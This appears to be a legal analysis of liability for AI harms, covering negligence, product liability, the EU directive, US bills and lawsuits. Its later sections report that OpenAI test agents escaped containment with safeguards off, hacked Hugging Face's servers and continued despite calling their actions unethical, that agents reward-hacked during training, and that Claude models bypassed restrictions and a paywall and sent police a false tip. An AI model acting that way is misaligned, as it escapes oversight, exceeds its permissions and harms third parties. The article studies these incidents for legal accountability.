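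Negligence law has a much older rule of this kind, called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse and hit a man in the street. He could not say what anyone had done wrong, but barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses when people handle them carefully, so the court let him rely on the accident as evidence of negligence. To use the rule, a plaintiff usually has to show that such an accident does not ordinarily happen without negligence, and that the defendant controlled the thing that caused it.

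Both conditions are hard for the patient to meet. People know from experience that a falling barrel usually means someone was careless, but nobody has enough experience with AI models to say that about a particular error. Even careful developers release models that make mistakes. Control is also divided among the model developer, the software company and the hospital.

| | *Res ipsa loquitur* | Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine |
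|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | An accident that ordinarily does not happen without negligence | Behaviour like a crime or intentional wrong, or a clear failure to meet legitimate safety expectations |
| What the plaintiff gains | The jury may infer negligence from the accident | The case reaches the jury without further evidence of breach |
| Main difficulty with AI | No one knows how often careful developers have such accidents | Someone must decide which behaviour is bad enough |

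The malfunction doctrine depends on the kind of behaviour, so a victim can use it without the missing statistics. An agent stealing a customer's money would easily qualify as a malfunction. The gentamicin error is less clear. The patient would argue that nobody expects a dosing tool to ignore kidney failure, and the software company would reply that everybody expects such tools to make some mistakes.

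The doctrine's drawback is that a jury may infer carelessness where there was none. If developers cannot yet reliably prevent a certain kind of behaviour, its occurrence is weak evidence that this developer was careless. The inference would still be useful because the developer holds the records. The developer could show the jury evidence that it had tested properly, or would have to explain why it had not.

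### Why the Taskforce thinks English law is enough

The Legal Statement includes none of these reforms because the Taskforce's job is to explain the law, not to propose changes. The Taskforce concludes that AI is no more difficult than other technologies the courts have dealt with, and that judges can extend the existing rules step by step. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) quotes its description of English law as a "well-developed flexible common law system". The Taskforce also expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies. The draft added that in many cases the cause of the harm will have nothing to do with the system's autonomy, for instance when a person has misused a tool.

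This confidence calls for some caution. Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) describes the Taskforce's task as promoting the use of English law for new technology. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers, whose members act for injured people, responded to the draft in *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) by asking for more on personal injury. More importantly, the Taskforce was asking whether English law can give an answer, and sometimes that answer is that the victim gets no compensation.

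Under English law, a person who suffers a loss generally bears it unless someone else was negligent or had promised to cover it. Someone injured by an AI system therefore gets no compensation if every company took reasonable care, or if the failure was too hard to predict. The same is likely if a stranger deliberately misused the system, since the Taskforce thinks a developer would rarely be liable for that.

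Greater autonomy makes the outcome of a negligence claim harder to predict. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the Taskforce's view that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. But A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce also thinks courts may struggle to hold providers of more autonomous AI liable without developing the law. These views can both be true. When a user only sets a goal and leaves the agent to pursue it, there is less reason to blame the user and more reason to look at the developer, but the victim still has to show what the developer should have done differently.

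The hospital patient is better placed than most victims. If his hospital belongs to an NHS Trust, the Trust's non-delegable duty could make it liable for a fault in the assistant even if the Trust took all reasonable steps to keep him safe. The Trust would then have to recover what it could from the software company. Someone injured at home by the same company's health app would have no Trust to sue. The UK's product liability law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, probably wouldn't help them either. The Act would generally apply if the faulty AI were built into an infusion pump, but not if the company supplied it purely as software. The Law Commission announced in July 2025 that it would review that distinction.

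## Does liability without fault solve the problem?

In a product liability claim, the patient who lost his hearing would have to prove that the dosing assistant was defective, instead of proving negligence by its maker. How much easier that is depends on the kind of defect.

American courts distinguish three kinds of product defect. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from the maker's own design, as when one glass bottle out of thousands has a crack. The victim can compare the bottle with a sound one, and the maker has to pay however careful its inspections were. A design defect is present in every copy of the product. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger.

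Someone harmed by an AI model's mistake will nearly always have to argue that the design or the warnings were defective. Every hospital that buys the assistant gets the same model, so there is no copy without the flaw to compare it with. In many American states, a victim who blames the design has to describe a reasonable alternative that would have made the product safer at an acceptable cost. The jury then weighs costs and benefits much as it would under Learned Hand's formula for negligence.

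Opacity makes this comparison difficult too, because nobody can say which change to the training data would have corrected the gentamicin dose, or whether it would have made other doses worse. The patient would do better to propose something his expert can test, such as an automatic check of kidney results. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* took a similar approach, relying on safety features that Tesla had left out.

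Some courts ask instead whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The patient then doesn't have to show that a safer design was possible, but people have only vague expectations of a new technology. Neither test helps him if the assistant was as good as anyone could have made it. If it makes fewer dosing mistakes than doctors do and the company clearly disclosed its error rate, a court could well find no defect, and he would bear his own loss, as he would under negligence law.

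### Treating frontier AI like explosives

Gabriel Weil would drop the requirement of a defect for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes that courts treat training and releasing such models as an abnormally dangerous activity, as they already treat blasting. A company that blasts rock near a house pays for any damage to it, even if the company did everything properly.

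| | Negligence | Product liability | Abnormally dangerous activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the victim must prove, besides harm | Carelessness that caused it | A defect that caused it | That the dangerous activity caused it |
| Where opacity gets in the way | Showing what care would have changed | Showing that a safer design was possible | Showing that the model caused the harm |
| Who bears the loss if a careful developer's model makes an unavoidable error | The victim | Usually the victim, unless the error makes the model defective | The developer |

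The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, sets two conditions for this kind of liability. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Weil argues that nobody yet knows how to make frontier models reliably safe, so a serious risk remains even when the developer is careful. Many people use these models, but only a few companies train them, which supports the claim that training is not in common use. A judge might still doubt that the risk is high enough, since most uses of a language model endanger nobody. An activity can also stop meeting the conditions. American lawyers once applied this kind of liability to flying, but most courts dropped it as aircraft became safer and more common.

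The main advantage of strict liability is that a court no longer has to decide which precautions were worth taking. In the invented example of the $50 million safety test, the developer won if the jury couldn't decide how much the test would have reduced the risk. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the disaster either way, so it has a reason to run the test if its own engineers think it worthwhile, and to pay for the pilot study if they are unsure. This incentive assumes that the developer could pay for a $20 billion disaster, which many could not.

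Strict liability also affects whether a developer releases a model at all, a point the economist Steven Shavell made about risky activities in general in 1980. Suppose a model would earn its developer $20 million a year but cause $30 million of harm, even with every reasonable precaution. A developer liable only for negligence would pay nothing and release the model, while a strictly liable developer would hold it back, which is the right result if nobody else benefits from the model. But if users would gain another $40 million that the developer cannot charge for, strict liability prevents a release that would have left society $30 million better off.

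Users might also take less care if the developer always pays. The hospital might stop checking the assistant's doses. But a strict rule for developers need not excuse anyone else, so the hospital could still be liable for its own negligence. A developer that expects to pay also has a reason to insist on checks and to cut off customers who skip them, though it loses that power once it publishes a model for anyone to download.

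### A claim under the EU's new rules

European Union legislators have chosen product liability. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces rules from 1985, and member states must write it into national law. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from 9 December. Suppose the software company first sold the assistant in 2027, and a patient in a German hospital suffers the gentamicin injury early in 2028.

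His claim requires a product, and software such as the assistant now counts as one, whether it runs on the hospital's computers or in the cloud. Lawyers used to disagree about whether software was a product, as Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung*. The German bill excludes bare source code and the content of digital files, such as e-books, according to slides by the German medical technology association BVMed (2026). Free and open-source software is exempt only if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity.

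He can sue the software company as the manufacturer. He can also sue the model developer as the maker of a component, if the model made the assistant defective. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative is liable too, so he doesn't have to pursue a company in California. A contract can't limit his claim.

Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same even if a third party, such as the doctor, also contributed to the damage. Only the victim's own fault, or that of someone he is responsible for, can reduce it. He can therefore claim his whole loss from the software company, which makes the doctor much less likely to become the "liability sink" that Porter and colleagues described.

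To get the company's evidence, he first has to make his claim plausible. Medical records that show failing kidneys and an ordinary dose may be enough. The court must then order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, but it cannot obtain results from tests the company never ran. Judges can protect trade secrets and require the company to present technical material in a form that is easy to understand. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a company may have to compile and classify evidence, not just hand over existing documents. That is a large change in countries where claimants could previously see little of the other side's files.

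He still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The assistant is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including foreseeable uses and any ability to keep learning after sale. Dosing patients with kidney disease is surely a foreseeable use. Under Article 10 of the Directive, the court presumes a defect in any of three situations:

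- the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when it has a duty to;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

The second presumption will be weaker for a while, because the AI Act's high-risk rules for systems embedded in products don't apply until August 2028. Until then, the patient may be able to rely on a breach of the medical device rules. The third presumption helps when a surgical robot hits a nurse with its arm, but an ordinary dose doesn't look like an obvious malfunction.

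Once the patient has proved a defect, the court presumes that it caused his injury if such defects typically cause that kind of damage. Too much gentamicin is a well-known cause of hearing loss, so he should easily meet this condition.

Article 10(4), the provision best suited to a black box, applies when technical or scientific complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure. If the patient shows that the defect or link is likely, the court must presume it unless the company rebuts the presumption. How much this adds depends on the country. A German judge normally has to be fully convinced of a fact, so having to show only that it is likely helps a claimant a great deal. In Ireland the ordinary standard is already "more likely than not", so the presumption may add little unless judges read "likely" as a lower standard. Reed Smith also reports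 that Finland and Sweden have drafted a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the Directive because it generally forbids states to set stricter or looser rules.

### The company's defences and the losses left out

The software company escapes liability if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the assistant, unless the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. The hospital that tests an assistant in March and uses a changed one in June is therefore better protected than it was. The model developer has its own defence if the fault lies in the assistant's design or in the instructions that the software company gave the developer. The patient can still recover from the software company even if the two companies argue about this for years.

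The development-risk defence matters most for AI. A company is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, when it sold the product or while it still controlled it. Discovering a defect doesn't require explaining it, so the defence should not succeed just because, as a developer might argue, nobody can fully understand a large model. If testers could have found the wrong doses by trying the assistant on records of kidney patients, the defence should fail. It is more likely to succeed when a model behaves dangerously only in conditions that no known test would have reproduced. Member states may exclude the defence, and Finland does. Germany keeps it, except for genetically engineered products.

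If the patient wins, he can recover for his injury and the income it cost him. He can also get money for pain and suffering if national law allows it. The Directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for work. Januschewsky notes that it removes the old €500 deductible for property damage. The patient generally has three years to bring a claim, starting when he knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and whom to sue. His right expires ten years after the company put the product on the market, or after 25 years if an injury took a long time to appear.

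The woman whose job application the screening software rejected gets no compensation under these rules, because a lost job opportunity is not one of the listed kinds of damage. An investor whose AI agent makes a ruinous trade gets none either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not for money the agent loses. The exclusion keeps the number of claims manageable, but much of the harm office software can do is financial.

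Reed Smith found in the summer of 2026 that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had written the Directive into national law. Twelve member states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky, bringing the total to at least four of the 27 states. In Austria, public consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

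The delay matters because a directive does not normally bind private companies until a state has made it part of national law. An Austrian patient injured by a product sold in the meantime would probably have to sue under the old rules. Judges must interpret those rules in line with the directive where they can, and the patient might also have a claim against the state for the delay.

### The directive that the Commission withdrew

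In September 2022, the European Commission proposed another law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would not have made anyone strictly liable. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, if the claimant proved certain kinds of fault, presume that the fault led to the system's output. The rejected job applicant might have used these rules in a discrimination claim.

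In its 2025 work programme, the Commission gave "no foreseeable agreement" as the reason for the withdrawal. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the wider motive was to simplify EU law and make the EU more competitive. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, answered that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, had also repeatedly said the Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

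However, the AI Act is not a substitute. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) explains that the Act is meant to prevent harm, not to decide who should compensate victims. The new product liability rules already treat AI companies much like the maker of a phone charger that explodes, which is what one of the campaigners, Green member Kim van Sparrentak, wants. But Europe still lacks an easier route to compensation for victims of discrimination and financial loss.

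Van Sparrentak has a stronger case when she asks for liability to cover testing and development. A manufacturer is exempt under the product liability rules if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. It could therefore be exempt if its model does damage during an internal test.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

American product liability is mostly state law, and its rules were made for physical goods. A lawsuit in Florida tested whether they cover a chatbot. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. She sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, the company's founders, and Google.

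In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of a federal district court, allowed most of the claims to go ahead. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about the app itself, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas and expressions in the conversations. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' words as speech, but Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that they were speech. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the possible maker of a component.

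There is a precedent for distinguishing an app from its words. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after using an encyclopedia to pick mushrooms. A federal appeals court refused to treat the ideas in the book as a product. It distinguished them from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A dosing assistant seems closer to a chart, but a general-purpose chatbot that gives the same advice in conversation is harder to classify.

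Conway's ruling has limited weight. She had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and other judges don't have to follow it. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle the case and several similar ones on undisclosed terms. As a result, no jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

### Three American bills

Congress could decide for every state whether AI is a product. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill to do so in September 2025. Their summary, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee as *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, describes a federal right to sue developers over defective designs, missing warnings, broken promises about a product and unreasonably dangerous products. Individuals, groups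 of victims, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General could sue. A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. The bill has not become law. It would end the argument about whether AI is a product, but people harmed by a defective design would still have to prove the defect.

Two model bills published in July 2026 give state legislatures a way to act without Congress. Both leave the state's name blank, and neither has legal force unless a legislature enacts it.

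The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, would class frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It would treat a model's outputs as part of the product, so the argument in *Garcia* about words would matter less. A developer could shift liability to a company that had substantially altered its model, but would have to prove the alteration, and routine fine-tuning wouldn't count. In the hospital case, the model developer would probably remain a manufacturer.

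To decide whether a model is defective, a court would consider whether people could in practice have stopped it, what safety measures the developer maintained and how well it tested the model. These are mostly questions about the developer's conduct, which product liability was supposed to leave aside. The bill makes them easier to answer by requiring developers to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If the records are missing, the court may assume they would have counted against the developer.

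The institute describes the bill as narrower than it is. Its summary, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), says that only the few companies training or controlling frontier models would be liable, and mentions a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in training. But the bill also treats a company as a frontier developer if it "develops, maintains, or controls" a capable enough general-purpose model, even if it never reached that threshold. Distributors and deployers can also be jointly and severally liable if their own acts helped cause the harm. A start-up that adapts another company's model could therefore be liable.

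The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is close to Weil's proposal. It would declare developing, training and releasing a frontier model abnormally dangerous, so judges would not have to apply the Restatement's conditions. The victim would not have to prove carelessness or a defect, and the developer could not argue in its defence that the model acted autonomously, which California already bars. The bill would cover only developers that both exceed the training threshold and control a frontier model. It would exempt hospitals and other deployers, but they could still be liable under other laws, so they would keep some incentive to take care.

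This liability would apply only to catastrophes, such as 100 deaths, serious injuries to 500 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months. The patient's injury alone falls far short, but the bill adds up the injuries that one developer's models cause over a year, so his could be one of 500. The threshold reserves the harshest rule for the largest dangers, but the boundary is odd, because patients injured by the same error would have to prove negligence or a defect if there were 499 of them but not if there were 500.

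### What happened to medical implants

Opponents of stricter liability fear it will discourage useful inventions. The best evidence comes from medicine. In the 1980s Vitek sold jaw implants coated with Teflon, which broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so the patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases, but at great expense. Makers of silicone breast implants faced mass litigation at about the same time. Large suppliers decided the small implant market wasn't worth the risk and stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

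Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo measured the effect in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). They compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, before and after 1990. Implant patenting fell by about 36% relative to the other devices. The suppliers' own polymer patenting did not change significantly. Innovation fell among companies further down the supply chain, which had lost their materials.

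An AI developer could react in the same way. If hospitals account for little of its revenue but much of its legal risk, it may forbid medical uses of its model, leaving the software company with nothing to build its assistant on. The comparison is imperfect because Teflon was a general-purpose material that the implant maker had chosen to put inside people's jaws, whereas a model's behaviour can be the source of the danger. A patent count also doesn't show whether the implants that were never developed would have been safe. And liability can encourage invention. In an earlier study, Galasso and Luo found that medical device patenting fell in American states that had limited the liability of doctors and hospitals, perhaps because healthcare providers then had less reason to buy safer equipment.

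In 1998, Congress responded to the implant shortage by protecting most suppliers of raw materials from these lawsuits. The same protection for model developers would keep models available to hospitals, but it would leave the patient to sue companies that know less about the model and can do less to make it safer.

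## Who answers when an AI agent attacks a third party?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the computers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Unlike the hospital and the employer, which chose to use the AI systems that harmed the patient and the job applicant, Hugging Face had not chosen to use the agents that attacked it. It had not bought the main model involved, and OpenAI never planned to sell that model.

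OpenAI had trained the models, set the test and run the agents, so the blame did not have to be divided among several companies, as it usually does. But nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI ordered or wanted the attack.

### What OpenAI's staff noticed

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement of 21 July that it had switched off some safeguards to find out the most the models could do. A developer has good reason to run such tests, because it needs to know how dangerous a model is before deciding how to protect the public from it. OpenAI meant the agents to stay in an isolated environment, but they got out and searched other companies' systems for the answers to the test.

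METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The weeks before the attack matter more to the question of fault. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and a complaint quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

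| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI allowed |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced it to the message board and decided not to stop the test |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident and closed some of the gaps |
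| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 10 and 11 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, by the complaint's dates |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing whose model was behind it |
| 19 and 20 July | An alert led OpenAI to its agents' activity, which it then connected to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its involvement |

OpenAI has since admitted that, with hindsight, some early signs could have led it to act sooner. The problem of many hands arose here within a single company. One team had seen an agent using the message board in May, and on-call staff had traced an alert to it in June, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the board.

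OpenAI and the state of California disagree about how the company learned of the attack. OpenAI says its own alert on 19 July led it to the agents and that it then notified Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. If the state is right, OpenAI's monitoring missed the attack. Even by OpenAI's account, more than a week passed between the first break-in and the alert.

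The training may have made the attack more likely. OpenAI found that during one training run, some agents had earned rewards after exploiting weaknesses in their environment instead of doing the task as intended. OpenAI had chosen what to reward, though nobody had told the agents to exploit those weaknesses.

### Suing on somebody else's behalf

Hugging Face would have the simplest case against OpenAI. It could sue for negligence, which doesn't require anyone at OpenAI to have known that an attack would happen. OpenAI was testing, without the usual safeguards, how well agents could hack, and some had already escaped, so an attack on somebody else's computers was surely a foreseeable kind of harm. OpenAI could answer that it had reasonably relied on the isolated environment, which is a much stronger argument for early May than for the second week of July. Hugging Face might still have trouble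 recovering purely financial losses.

Hugging Face has shown no sign of suing. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* called a lawsuit unlikely, since the two companies had praised each other over the following fortnight. A company that depends on good relations with AI developers may have little to gain from suing one.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing someone else's computer without permission or causing it to be accessed that way. That law lets the computer's owner sue, but LASST doesn't own Hugging Face's servers. It therefore relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, under which a plaintiff can challenge a business practice for breaking another law.

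To use that law, LASST has to show that it lost money or property itself. It says its staff gave up dozens of hours of other work to brief regulators and the public about the attack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, when it let a doctors' association sue an insurer based on the staff time spent responding to the insurer's policy. The time has to serve the organisation's existing mission and can't be preparation for the lawsuit, so OpenAI will probably question what the briefings were for.

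LASST is asking for a court order forbidding OpenAI to knowingly access other people's computers without authorisation, directly or through agents. It is not seeking damages. The law already forbids such access, but a company that disobeys a court order can be held in contempt, and punishing contempt is quicker than proving a new violation. But the order would cover only knowing access, so another accidental escape might not breach it. OpenAI calls the attack a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

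California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He does not have to show that the state lost money. He mainly claims that the way OpenAI tests models is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community. In the complaint, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

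Public nuisance law originally covered problems such as blocked roads and foul smells, and American courts disagree about how far it extends. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in houses because they had promoted it knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply public nuisance law to a company's marketing of opioids. The California precedent helps Bonta because liability depended on whether the companies knew of the hazard. The state can argue that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and its test environment was leaking, even if no one there knew the agents would attack Hugging Face.

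Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring. The agents' autonomy hardly matters to this claim, which depends on what the company said and what its staff did. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by withholding details of other incidents (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

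The Unfair Competition Law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once, the total would be at most $200,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. The total would be far larger if the court instead counted every user who relied on a misleading promise. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either penalty.

OpenAI replied that the state "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). A company spokesman described its response since July as "extensive and transparent" (Farrell, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*, 2026). OpenAI may be right that other labs share the problem, but that is not much of a defence. A whole industry can be careless, and if every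 lab had identified the problem, OpenAI can hardly say that nobody could have expected it.

### Anthropic's disclosures and a suit against five developers

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

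In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip through a website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Unlike the attack on Hugging Face, the false tip didn't require the model to break into anything, because anyone may use a police tip form. The tip seems to have done little damage, but it could have sent detectives after an innocent person. The law is hard to apply here too, because making a false report is generally a crime only if the person making it knows that it is false, and no person made this one. Anthropic also took longer to notice this single message than OpenAI took to notice hundreds of agents attacking a company. Small incidents are easier to miss, and their victims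 may not realise that an AI agent was involved.

Four organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen, have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. Their November 2026 complaint, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, cites the Philadelphia tip and an incident in which Claude got round a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data.

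These plaintiffs try to use opacity against the developers, although it usually helps the defendant. They allege that the models are "black boxes" that the companies do not fully understand and know they cannot reliably control, and that continuing to build them is unfair to the public. Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the companies themselves, including warnings by their chief executives and Anthropic's statement that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

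This approach avoids having to explain any particular failure, but it makes the case harder to tie to a particular plaintiff's loss. A judge may also be reluctant to supervise how five companies develop AI. Bonta's suit is narrower and rests on a known series of decisions at one company, so a court has much more specific conduct to evaluate.

No court appears to have ruled on any of these three complaints by early December 2026. Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. On 28 September the state's attorney general asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI developing models without independent oversight.

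### "The AI did it"

LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026. Under this section, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

The defendant can still raise other defences and offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If Hugging Face sued for negligence, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that its agents had acted by themselves, but it could argue that a careful developer would not have foreseen the attack, or that Hugging Face's own security was poor.

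The section helps less with the computer crime law, which requires the plaintiff to prove knowledge. When OpenAI says that none of its staff knew the agents would enter Hugging Face's computers, it is denying part of LASST's case rather than blaming the agents. Suppose a law stopped dog owners from arguing that a dog had bitten somebody of its own accord. An owner could no longer use that argument to avoid paying for the bite, but the law wouldn't prove that the owner had set the dog on the victim.

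Judges will have to separate the two arguments because both rest on the same facts. If OpenAI says "Our agents did this without instructions" as a reason not to pay, that sounds like the forbidden defence, but it can probably say the same thing as evidence of what its staff knew.

There is also a question about whose harm counts, because the section refers to harm to the plaintiff and the agents did nothing to LASST's computers. OpenAI could argue that LASST lost those hours because it chose to hold briefings, and that question of causation remains open.

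The section does not apply to criminal trials, so a prosecutor would have to prove a guilty state of mind without it. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), a statement by Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, describes the section as binding civil defendants. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

### Can a company intend what none of its staff intended?

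The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out that no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. California's law requires only that a person acted knowingly, but that may be just as hard to show.

*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) describes two arguments by LASST. The first is that the agents themselves "knowingly" broke in. LASST cites METR's finding that some agents, in their written reasoning, described their actions as "out of scope and unethical". If an employee had written that and carried on, OpenAI would be in serious trouble. Since a 1909 Supreme Court case about railway rebates, American companies have been criminally liable for what employees do in the course of their jobs when they act at least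 partly for the company's benefit.

However, American law treats a computer program as a tool, so it has no knowledge to pass on to its owner. One could argue that this should change as agents take over employees' work, since otherwise a company could reduce its risk of criminal liability by replacing people with software. But a court would then be convicting a company based on text that may not match the process behind the model's actions, and punishing it for a guilty mind that no human had.

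LASST also argues that OpenAI's staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Under the Supreme Court's definition of wilful blindness, from a 2011 patent case, a defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The staff on call in June may have been wrong not to stop the test, but they made that decision after looking into the alert, which is nearly the opposite of avoiding the truth. LASST's argument would be stronger with evidence that someone refused to investigate because the answer might have delayed the tests.

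A prosecutor could also try adding together what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash, using several cheques at a time, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals. A federal appeals court upheld the bank's conviction and accepted that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. In OpenAI's case, that sum would include what was known by the team that saw the message board in May, the staff who traced the alert in June and whoever knew that the safeguards were off.

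Not every court accepts this method. In a 2010 case about false claims for government money, another federal appeals court refused to let a jury find that a company had a guilty state of mind by adding together what innocent employees knew. Even where a court allows this, the public record shows only that OpenAI's staff collectively knew the agents were dangerous and had got out before, not that they knew the agents would enter another company's computers. Evidence that staff knew at the time about an earlier attack would change this. OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems in May, but the attack did not become public until after July.

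Under Australia's federal criminal code, a prosecutor can instead prove a company's intention, knowledge or recklessness by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. Bonta similarly alleges that the attack resulted from a culture that put growth and rapid development above safety, but his suit is civil, so he doesn't need to prove criminal intent.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on which state of mind the law requires:

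| The law requires | What someone would have to prove about OpenAI | How the known facts fit |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | That someone there wanted the agents to break in | Badly |
| Knowledge | That someone there knew they would, or was wilfully blind to it | Poorly, without new evidence |
| Recklessness | That someone there was aware of a serious risk and unreasonably took it | Fairly well, if the people who resumed the tests knew about the earlier signs |
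| Negligence | That a reasonable developer would have stopped the tests or contained the agents better | Well |
| Nothing (strict liability) | Only that its agents caused the harm | Very well |

### The Hawley and Murphy bill

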